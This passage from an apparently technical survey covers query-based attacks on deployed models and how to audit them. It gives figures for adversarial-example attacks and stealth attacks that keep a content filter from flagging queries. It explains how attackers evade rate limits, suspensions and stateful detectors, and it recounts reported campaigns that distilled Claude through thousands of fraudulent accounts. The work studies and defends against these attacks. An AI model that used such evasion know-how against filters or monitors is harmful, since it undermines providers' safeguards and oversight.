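| Ilyas, 2018 | top score | chosen | at most 5% | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Ilyas, 2018 | label | chosen | at most 5% | 2,700,000 | 90% |
| HopSkipJump, 2019 | label | any | typical 2.5% | 1,000 | half |
| HopSkipJump, 2019 | label | any | typical 0.2% | 20,000 | half |
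| HopSkipJump, 2019 | label | chosen | at most 9.1% | 20,000 | half |
| RayS, measured 2023 | label | any | at most 3.1% | 328 | half |
| PARS-OPT, 2025 | label, plus two other models | any | typical 3.2% or less | 10,000 | 78.8% |
| GuidedRay, 2026 | label | chosen | at most 20% | 5,000 | 40.2% |

The 1.2 million queries in the first row overstate what an attacker needs. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack until it could hardly shrink the change to each image any further, and they averaged the count over only 20 images. Changes that people barely notice took far fewer queries. In one example, they gradually turned a picture of a Dalmatian into one of a cat while the model kept classifying it as a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, the picture would clearly have looked like a cat to people.

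When Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack under the same conditions, HopSkipJump reached a typical change of 0.6% with 5,000 queries, slightly smaller than the Boundary Attack reached with 20,000. Counts for the same attack also vary between papers. Debenedetti and colleagues, who used some later optimisations, needed 4,555 queries to bring the Boundary Attack down to a typical change of 2.6%, while in Chen and colleagues' comparison it was at 8.2% after 5,000. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

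In the 2018 experiments, the attacker needed more than 200 times as many queries when the scores were hidden. With scores, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate of the direction. Without them, they replaced each score with a substitute, which they got by adding random noise to the picture 50 times and checking how often the label stayed the same, so each estimate took 2,500 queries. HopSkipJump doesn't need a substitute score because it works at the boundary, where a small step can change the label. With 20,000 queries it forced a chosen label on half the images, though with nearly twice the permitted change. Hiding scores still increases the number of queries an attack needs, but probably by much less than the 2018 figures suggest.

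Recent work has mostly improved what an attacker can do with a few thousand queries. GuidedRay starts from a picture that belongs to the chosen class and tests many varied versions of it, using one query for each, until one gives a usable direction. With 5,000 queries it fooled the model on 40.2% of ImageNet images, against 35.5% for the best of the five older attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested. Giving it 30 example pictures instead of one raised the rate to 77.4%. However, these attacks were allowed to make large changes, up to 20% of each pixel's range. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the limit was 3% and GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images, compared with 69.5% for the best older attack.

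Attackers can also use other models to avoid many of the queries. PARS-OPT uses two models that the attacker can fully inspect to calculate promising directions for changing an image, then tests those directions on the target. It fooled CLIP, a model that links images and text, on 48.7% of images within 2,000 queries, compared with 16.2% for the version that didn't use the two models. Attackers might also be able to use a copy of the target in this way.

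Training a model on adversarial examples can protect it more than a tighter query limit does. Yuan and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way. With 5,000 queries, GuidedRay's success rate was 5.7%, compared with 81.0% against the ordinary classifier. Cutting the budget to 500 queries reduced the success rate against the ordinary classifier to 14.4%.

Rate limits and prices alone are weak obstacles to attacks that use this many queries. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes and 1.2 million would take about 11 hours. Ilyas and colleagues give a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for another service, so 20,000 queries there would cost about $48.

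Automated searches for failures in a language model's safeguards also rely on repeated queries, although these counts for images don't carry over to text.

### Queries that the system flags

Most of this research counts every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this misses the attacker's main cost when the target is a filter for harmful content. They call a query flagged if the filter classifies it as bad, regardless of whether it really is. An allowed query costs the attacker a fraction of a cent or a little time, whereas a series of flagged ones can lead to suspension. They therefore write the cost of an attack as

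*Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged

where *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query and *c*_flagged the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

Decision-based attacks make many queries that a filter would flag because they work close to the decision boundary. To reach a typical change of 2.6% on ImageNet, HopSkipJump made 1,752 queries, of which a filter would flag 953. RayS made 328 queries in its own test, but 244 of them were flagged. Better attacks had reduced flagged queries only by making fewer queries overall.

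An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by making more queries overall. Repeatedly halving an interval to a precision of a thousandth takes ten queries, and the filter flags about five of them. If the attacker instead starts at the allowed end and moves towards the original in steps of a thousandth, the filter flags only the last query, but the search can take 1,000. Taking coarse steps first and then fine ones leads to two flagged queries and at most about 63 in total. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, in which the goal is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

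Debenedetti and colleagues tested two attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images. The ordinary RayS attack took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and their stealthier version took 311, with 79 flagged. The changes to the images were noticeable, with pixel values shifted by up to 32 on a 255-step scale, partly because a real service accepts only whole-number values. The detector's API did not penalise flagged queries, so the team estimated how many accounts each attack would need on a social network that did. Meta's published rules restricted an account for a day after seven violations. At seven flagged queries per account, the ordinary attack would need 25 accounts and the stealthier one 12.

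Making more allowed queries to avoid flagged ones is not always worthwhile. HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to test directions, and about half of those tests are inevitably flagged. Replacing them with step-by-step distance measurements cut flagged queries by only about a third while multiplying the allowed ones by roughly 1,400.

In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) work out what this would mean on X, assuming that the site suspends an account after ten violations. An ordinary attack, with half its queries flagged, would lose its account after about 20 posts. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump makes about a million allowed queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts, but at 2,400 posts per account per day, making the allowed ones in a single day would take about 400 accounts. Their method divides each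 search interval according to how heavily flagged queries are weighted relative to allowed ones. When one flagged query counts as much as 1,000 allowed ones, halving the intervals instead gives a weighted query total about 2.5 times as high.

Account suspension and rate limits work better together than alone, because an attacker who avoids flagged queries has to send many more allowed ones. But an auditor measuring how much harmful content a filter catches has to send it harmful content, and the better the filter works, the more of the auditor's queries it will flag.

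## What rate limits and monitoring stop, and what they miss

A rate limit slows down a single account. If a task takes *Q* queries and the limit is *r* queries per day, one account needs *Q*/*r* days, while *N* accounts sharing the work need *Q*/(*N* × *r*) days. If the provider halves the limit, an attacker can make up for it by opening twice as many accounts. The protection therefore depends less on the limit than on the money, identity documents and effort needed to open another account.

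Caps still give the provider time to notice an attack that needs a very large number of queries. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the final layer of one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models would need under 400 million queries, which could take a single account up to 18 days at 15,000 requests per minute. Distillation with 30,000 prompts takes an hour or two even on a low tier, so a cap gives the provider almost no time to notice it.

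### Making suspicious queries cost more

A provider could instead demand more computing time per query from accounts that seem to be learning an unusual amount about the model. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed making the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzles get harder as the account's queries reveal more.

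The server sends a piece of text, and the customer's computer tries different endings until the hash of the whole text begins with *k* zeros in binary. A hash is a number calculated from a text that is always the same for that text but otherwise looks random. Finding a suitable ending takes 2^*k* attempts on average, or about a million if *k* is 20. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can always check the solution with a single calculation.

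The provider estimates how much a query reveals by training 50 to 250 additional models on its own training data and having them vote on the answer. The more the models disagree, the higher the estimate. The server adds up these estimates for each account and compares the total with what an ordinary customer would have accumulated after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzles grows exponentially with the difference.

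The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts small pictures into ten classes. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the classifier's answers.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| Attacker with pictures of other things | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
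| Attacker with artificial pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Attacker with relevant pictures | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

The attacker with relevant pictures made the best copy and had to do almost no extra computation, because those queries looked like an ordinary customer's. The puzzles mainly hinder attackers who lack suitable data, and even they need only 6.6 hours on an ordinary processor, which they can split among several machines.

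Splitting the queries among several accounts should also make the puzzles easier, since the server keeps a separate total for each. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately instead, but leave this for future work. Training 50 extra models was feasible for small image classifiers, but would take an enormous amount of computing power for a large language model.

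### Measuring the distances between queries

Other defences try to recognise an attack from its queries. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, as the distances between random points in a box do. The copying attacks they studied relied on artificial images, many made by changing an earlier image by a fixed amount, so the same few distances kept recurring.

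For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the closest stored image from the same client that received the same label. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops the extreme ones and uses a standard statistical test to score how closely the rest fit a bell curve. Scores range from 0 to 1, with lower scores for a worse fit, and PRADA reports an attack if the score is below a threshold.

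On a model that recognised handwritten digits, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and raised no false alarms. Both attacks switched from real to artificial images after 100 queries, so PRADA needed only 20 or 30 artificial images to detect them. It took 5,560 queries to detect an attack that began with 5,000 random images.

The method worked less well on a model for traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.90, it missed one attack. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but also caused many false alarms for simulated customers who sent a series of photographs of the same sign, as a car might while driving towards it. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA might not suit every service.

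The PRADA paper also acknowledges that an attacker could escape detection by using enough clients, because PRADA examines each client separately. An attacker with only one account could add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. The paper estimates that this would take at least three to ten dummy queries for each useful one, turning a budget of 30,000 queries into 120,000 or more.

Later attacks avoided the problem by sending real photographs. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA fails to detect KnockoffNets, an attack that copies a model using ordinary pictures of unrelated things. PRADA does even worse on text queries, where *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that the original method flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers.

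### Comparing queries with earlier ones

Someone looking for an altered image that a model will misclassify has to send many near-copies of the same picture, which are easier to recognise. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for these queries. It uses a neural network trained to represent each image as 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike to people get similar numbers even if one is slightly rotated or brighter. The provider stores these numbers for each account. When a new image arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier images from that account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the provider cancels the account.

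They tested the detector on another CIFAR-10 classifier. The Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries to produce one adversarial example and set off 288 detections. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison. Both still succeeded every time, but the attacker would have needed a new account after each detection. One adversarial example would therefore have required nearly 300 accounts with the Boundary Attack and more than 6,000 with the label-only attack.

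Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images. If false alarms fell at random, a customer who sent 1,000 ordinary images would have a 63% chance of at least one, and a customer who sent 30,000 could expect about 30. The researchers add that a provider may need a lower rate in practice. Storage is less of an obstacle. They calculated that keeping 100 hours of history would cost at most 14 cents per user per month, even for customers who sent 1,800 images every minute.

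The detector cannot detect an attack if the attacker prepares the picture on other models and sends only the finished version. It also cannot stop an attacker who will accept any mistake. The classifier in the test was right 92% of the time, so an attacker could expect to find an error after about 13 ordinary pictures.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) doubted in *Blacklight* that cancelling accounts would stop a determined attacker. When they tested the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10, it detected the attacks but flagged fewer than 2% of their queries, partly because it erased its records after each detection. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. Blacklight therefore compares each query with those from all accounts, and the provider refuses matching queries without suspending anyone.

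To make this fast enough, Blacklight reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values, so that tiny changes disappear, and lines them up in one long row.
2. It calculates a hash for every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for some kinds of image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 such runs.
3. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint. A secret value in the calculation prevents attackers from predicting which runs these will be.
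4. It flags a new picture if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any stored picture.

Two nearly identical pictures share most of their runs, so their fingerprints usually match. Blacklight could compare a picture with 100,000 stored fingerprints in a few milliseconds.

In tests on four sets of images, Blacklight detected four of the five attack methods after an average of two to seven queries. The Boundary Attack, which makes larger changes at the start, took 19 to 48. The false positive rate was below 0.1%. When Blacklight refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The provider clears the stored fingerprints every day or two. An attacker could wait for this after each refusal, but the fastest attack would then take about three years.

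Refusing queries also does less damage than cancelling accounts when the detector is wrong. An ordinary customer loses one answer and can carry on.

The threshold determines how many attacks and how many ordinary queries the detector flags. When Li and colleagues allowed attackers to make larger changes to the CIFAR-10 pictures, two of the attacks began to escape detection. Lowering the required match from 25 hashes to 15 caught many of the attacks that had escaped, but raised the false positive rate from zero to 0.74%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) show that this trade-off is fundamental to stateful defences and derive upper bounds on how often they can detect attacks. Attackers who adapt their queries to the detector have also weakened such defences.

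Checking for near-identical queries does little against distillation, because a distiller wants varied prompts. A version of this check for text would be far more likely to flag an auditor who rewords the same questions than a distiller.

### Testing a whole window of traffic

In June 2026, Liu, Guo and Dong proposed a detector for distillation and other copying of language models. It takes a window of 1,500 prompts, from one account or from many, and checks whether they differ as a group from the provider's normal traffic. It doesn't judge prompts one by one, because a question copied from a school test looks the same whoever sends it.

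A small language model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which makes it possible to calculate how similar any two prompts are. The detector then compares the window with an equally large batch of past prompts that the provider believes to be innocent, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

average similarity within the window + average similarity within the past batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

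If both batches contain the same kinds of prompt, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is instead 0.60 within the window, 0.50 within the past batch, and 0.45 between prompts from the two, the result is 0.60 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20, which suggests that the window contains something unusual.

The provider sets the threshold for a suspicious result by comparing innocent batches with one another 1,000 times and taking the 95th percentile, so it needs no examples of attacks. The detector raised far fewer false alarms than the 5% that a 95th percentile might suggest, probably because it compares each new window with 20 past batches and averages the results.

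The tests covered fourteen combinations of attack and ordinary prompts. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of windows that contained only ordinary prompts. Its success at detecting attacks in the other windows depended on how thinly the attack prompts were spread among ordinary ones.

| Share of attack prompts | Attack prompts in a window of 1,500 | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% |
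| 10% | 150 | 93.7% |
| 25% | 375 | 100% |
| 50% | 750 | 100% |
| 100% | 1,500 | 100% |

One of the older methods that Liu, Guo and Dong adapted for comparison detected 70.5% of the windows with 5% attack prompts, more than the new detector did, but it also flagged 14.2% of the innocent windows. The new detector worked much better on larger windows. On five of the combinations, it found 74.4% of the windows with 5% attack prompts when each window held 1,500 prompts, but only 1.2% when each held 100.

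The method also needs clean records of past traffic. When 1% of the supposedly innocent prompts in those records came from an attacker, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% of the prompts did, the detector flagged 62.7% of innocent windows, because ordinary traffic no longer resembled the contaminated records. A provider that has unknowingly served a distiller for months could easily have this problem.

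In October 2026, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues tested the detector under harder conditions, with batches of only 50 prompts. The detector caught all 20 batches from an attack that generates prompts from templates and follow-up questions, but none of the 20 from an attack that used a varied collection of existing prompts, most of them real users' requests to chatbots. The test included only four innocent batches, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. Small batches put the detector at a disadvantage, but larger ones would not necessarily help against a distiller whose prompts have the same distribution as everyone else's.

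An auditor's prompts often come from templates and concentrate on a few subjects. The detector measures only how unusual the traffic is, so it could flag the auditor and miss a careful distiller.

### Three distillation campaigns

Anthropic has given the most detailed public account of distillation against a commercial model. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access to American models.

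| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training data for a reasoning model. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to guide another model's training. Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

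Repetition in the prompts helped expose the campaigns. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. Any company might send that prompt, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Much of the other evidence came from sources other than the text of the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and request metadata (technical details attached to each request), which it says led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it checked the timing of the activity against the company's published product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same activity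 on their own platforms. The academic detectors can't use any of this information because they work only from the queries.

The 16 million exchanges averaged about 667 for each of the 24,000 accounts. If each answer had 300 tokens, an account on Anthropic's current Start tier could collect 667 answers in about two minutes. Anthropic would have had to limit each account to fewer than two exchanges per day to make the collection take a year. At that rate, the auditor with 30,000 prompts would need 45 years.

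The mean hides large differences, however. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so it must have averaged between about 3,400 and 34,000 per account. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. Anthropic does not give the number of accounts for each campaign, and the mean does not show how unevenly the accounts within a campaign were used. A lower cap would have hindered Moonshot more than a network that could spread its queries over thousands of accounts.

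Suspending accounts had a similar weakness. According to Anthropic, the proxy networks replaced each banned account with a new one. They spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that also sell access to Claude, and at least one network mixed distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests. The window detector's results suggest why such mixing works, since the detector becomes unreliable when the attack makes up less than a tenth of the traffic in a window. A provider would have to work out which accounts belong together before it could test their prompts as a group.

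Anthropic responded with classifiers to detect patterns typical of distillation, including attempts to draw out the model's reasoning, and tools to find coordinated groups of accounts. It shares technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had often exploited. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation, which could complicate outside measurements.

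Anthropic did not publish how many innocent accounts its systems flagged, and it cannot know how many campaigns they missed. The only campaign it mentions catching in progress is MiniMax's, which had reached 13 million exchanges by the time of the report. Monitoring did let Anthropic identify who was probably responsible, which a cap or a higher price could not have done.

### How much distillation explains

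The US government has since made similar accusations. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that three American security agencies issued an advisory on September 8, 2026 accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

People disagree about how much distillation accounts for the progress of Chinese models. Anthropic says the rapid advances of the laboratories it named depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors. In talks with the United States in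 July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

The number of exchanges measures how much text the laboratories collected, but not how much that text improved their models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and no outsider has the data to do this. Anthropic also has a position to defend, since it supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are.

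### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and a detector that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag

- 100 × 0.90 = 90 attackers
- 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 innocent customers.

Only about 8% of the flagged accounts, 90 out of 1,090, belong to attackers. If the provider automatically suspended every flagged account, it would cut off 11 innocent customers for every attacker. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Catching the last ten attackers would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8% to 9%.

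Published false positive rates also use different units. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's 0.1% is per image, while Liu, Guo and Dong's 0.3% is per window of 1,500 prompts. A provider that tests every account repeatedly will accumulate false alarms. If it ran the detector in the example once a day and the errors were independent, it would flag nearly 3% of innocent accounts within a month, or about 30,000 customers. In practice, it would probably flag the same unusual customers repeatedly, so it would affect fewer customers but cause each of them more trouble.

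A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if it uses information the first check did not. Suppose 80% of the flagged attackers share a payment method with another flagged account, but only 1% of the flagged innocent customers do. The second check would then cut the original 1,090 accounts to 72 attackers and ten innocent customers, few enough for staff to examine individually. This is one reason evidence such as shared payments and coordinated timing is valuable, although attackers who use a different payment method for each account would evade this check.

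An auditor who sends thousands of similar prompts about weapons or cyberattacks would be much more likely than a typical customer to be among the 1,000 flagged by mistake. Most people who use a model to write emails or summarise documents would never come near the threshold.

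## How many queries an audit needs

An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries has to send about 30,000 queries, the number in the running example. Other audits need anything from a few dozen queries to several million. The number depends mainly on what the auditor wants to find out, so the auditor can usually work it out before opening an account.

### Rare failures

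Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of the queries that interest the auditor, who sends *n* of them, chosen independently. Each query passes without a failure with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of queries, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* must be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. A failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore requires 29,956 queries for a 95% chance and about 6,931 for a 50% chance. At a failure rate of one in a million, a 95% chance requires about 3 million queries.

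The same formula helps to interpret an audit that finds no failures. After 30,000 queries without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, but not that it is zero. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the audit would have had only a 26% chance of finding a failure, yet a service that answered 10 million such queries a day would average 100 failures a day.

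Measuring how often a failure occurs takes many more queries than detecting it. Three failures in 30,000 queries are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2 and nearly 3 in 10,000. To estimate a true rate *p* to within 20% of its value, the auditor needs about 96/*p* queries, or 960,000 if the rate is one in 10,000.

The auditor also has to decide which answers are failures. If the auditor uses software that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless answers as failures, 30,000 queries will produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real failures. Reading 33 answers by hand is easy, but 960,000 queries would produce more than 1,000 to read.

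### Differences between groups

An audit for discrimination usually compares averages. Suppose a model approves a share *p*ₐ of applicants from one group and *p*_b from another, and the auditor sends *n* applications from each. The standard error of the measured gap is

√(*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)/*n* + *p*_b(1 − *p*_b)/*n*)

The standard error of the difference between two groups' approval rates, with *n* applications per group, is largest when both rates are 50%, where it equals √(0.5/*n*). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, so at those rates a margin of two percentage points requires 4,802 applications per group, or about 9,600 in total. If both approval rates are near 10%, 1,729 per group are enough. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number of applications needed.

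These calculations assume that the queries are independent, which reworded versions of one question are not. If the auditor writes *k* versions of each question and the results for the same question have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. With 300 questions in 100 versions each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The 30,000 queries then measure an average rate about as precisely as 5,000 independent ones.

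The next table converts these budgets into time and money. The times are for 300-token answers on Anthropic's Start tier, whose output limit allows 333 of them per minute. Prices differ between models, so the costs are based on a round figure of one cent per query.

| What the auditor wants | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two groups, within two points | 9,600 | 29 minutes | $96 |
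| 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure | 30,000 | 1.5 hours | $300 |
| Gap between two groups, within one point | 38,400 | 1.9 hours | $384 |
| Rate of a one-in-10,000 failure, within a fifth | 960,000 | 2 days | $9,600 |
| 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure | 3 million | 6 days | $30,000 |

At that price, the Start tier's $500 monthly cap covers any one of the first three audits, but the fourth would take 20 months unless the auditor moved to a higher tier. Each row covers only one question about one version of a model. An auditor who wants a separate result for each of 20 languages needs 20 times as many queries, and has to start again when the provider updates the model.

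### Stopping early

An auditor who fixes the number of queries in advance may keep sending them long after the answer is clear. Sequential tests let the auditor stop earlier, using stopping rules designed for repeated checks of the data. Running an ordinary significance test after every query and stopping at the first positive result would be a mistake, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

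*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tries this on small neural networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The audit tests whether the gap between the rates for men and women exceeds five percentage points. After each query, it finds the pair of rates that best fits the answers so far among pairs more than five points apart, and the best-fitting pair among the rest. It declares a violation once the first pair makes the answers 16 times as likely as the second does, and compliance once the second makes them 4.75 times as likely as the first does. If it reaches neither threshold within 4,000 queries, or runs out of people to ask about, the result is inconclusive.

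The table shows the results for one of their models on two sets of census data, Adult and ACS, averaged over 20 runs. The fixed audit used 4,000 queries, or 3,362 in the last row, where no more people were available. In two of the rows, the comparison covers only people who actually earn more than $50,000.

| Data | True gap | Queries when stopping early | Correct when stopping early | Correct with fixed number |
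|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 100% |
| ACS, everyone | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 100% |
| ACS, high earners | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 95% |
| Adult, high earners | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 100% |

Stopping early saved 95% of the queries when the gap was far above the tolerance. When the gap was close to the tolerance, stopping early saved much less and the audit often reached no verdict. This is because the number of queries needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the gap and the tolerance. All of the early-stopping audit's errors were inconclusive results, which the researchers counted as wrong.

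The last row makes the fixed audit look better than it was. It queried everyone in the pool the researchers had used to calculate the true gap, so it could not get the answer wrong. The stopping thresholds come from a theory for simpler tests, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that these thresholds guarantee a particular error rate.

Access to the model's raw scores sometimes reduced the number further, from 2,349 queries to 708 for ACS and from 191 to 77 for Adult. Among high earners in ACS, however, it raised the average from 2,711 queries to 3,329 and usually left the result inconclusive. An audit based on raw scores also measures the gap in average scores, which can differ from the gap in the decisions that affect people.

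### Forecasting from near misses

An auditor can also learn from queries that don't produce a failure. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. A prompt with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly look safe in a test, but it is a million times more likely to produce a harmful answer than one with a probability of one in a trillion.

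Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts than the one they test. The logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor again gives exponents of −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

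Researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and tried to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the share rose to 86%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

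This hundredfold saving is in prompts, and an outside auditor may need many queries for each prompt. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested. In most experiments they read off the probability the model assigned to a particular harmful answer or keyword, which takes one pass through the model per prompt. An auditor who sees only text has to repeat each prompt and count the harmful answers. Repeating 900 prompts 100 times each takes 90,000 queries and would rarely detect probabilities far below 1%. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so it does not cover attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's refusals.

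### Choosing informative queries

Comparing two separate groups of applicants takes many queries partly because applicants differ in much besides their group. If the auditor sends each application twice and changes only the group, those other differences cancel. If the decision changes in 5% of the pairs, a margin of error of two percentage points takes about 480 pairs, or 960 queries, a tenth of the earlier figure.

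Such pairs measure only the direct effect of the changed entry. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) gives the example of a lender that has removed applicants' precise location from its model. Changing only the location has no effect, but moving also changes an applicant's commuting distance, which the model still uses.

CAFÉ tests whether a model still depends on a feature that its owner was supposed to remove. The auditor supplies a diagram of which features influence which others. For each test case, CAFÉ changes the feature, recalculates everything that depends on it and compares the model's predictions before and after the change. If the model ignores the feature and everything downstream of it, and always gives the same answer to the same input, the two predictions must be identical. Any difference is therefore evidence of a problem, assuming the diagram is correct, and there is no noise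 to average out.

An audit of 240 test cases took between 6,240 and 31,200 queries, including optional queries that locate the problem. SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each feature contributes to a prediction, would have needed about 2.5 million for the same cases. In the main tests, CAFÉ flagged all 120 models that still depended on the feature and none of the 30 that did not. Methods that change only the feature itself missed all 30 models that the researchers had retrained without it. On the Adult census data, CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained after such retraining, because another column recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife.

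The savings depend on what the auditor already knows. When Mazhar and Galhotra added one false link to the diagram, CAFÉ wrongly flagged 93% of the clean models on one dataset and 80% on the other. Their tests used small classifiers that give repeatable answers. A language model can word its answers to identical queries differently each time, so the auditor would have to repeat the queries and average again.

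### Detecting a substitute model

Auditors may also need to check which model they are testing. Gateways are companies that resell access to many developers' models through a single API. A gateway could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. If it does this for only a fraction *ε* of requests, most of the answers an auditor sees will still come from the model they requested.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proposes an audit called IRIS, which requests random numbers or strings from the API. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. IRIS trains a classifier on answers from known models, then scores how unusual each new answer would be for the advertised model. An answer whose score exceeds a threshold is called a tell.

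Suppose the gateway diverts a share *ε* of requests to the cheaper model, which produces a tell with probability *q*, and the advertised model almost never produces one. Each query then has a probability of *εq* of producing a tell. As with any rare failure, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/(*εq*) queries. If the gateway diverts 5% of requests and every diverted answer is a tell, the auditor needs about 60 queries. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/*ε*, so halving the diverted share doubles it.
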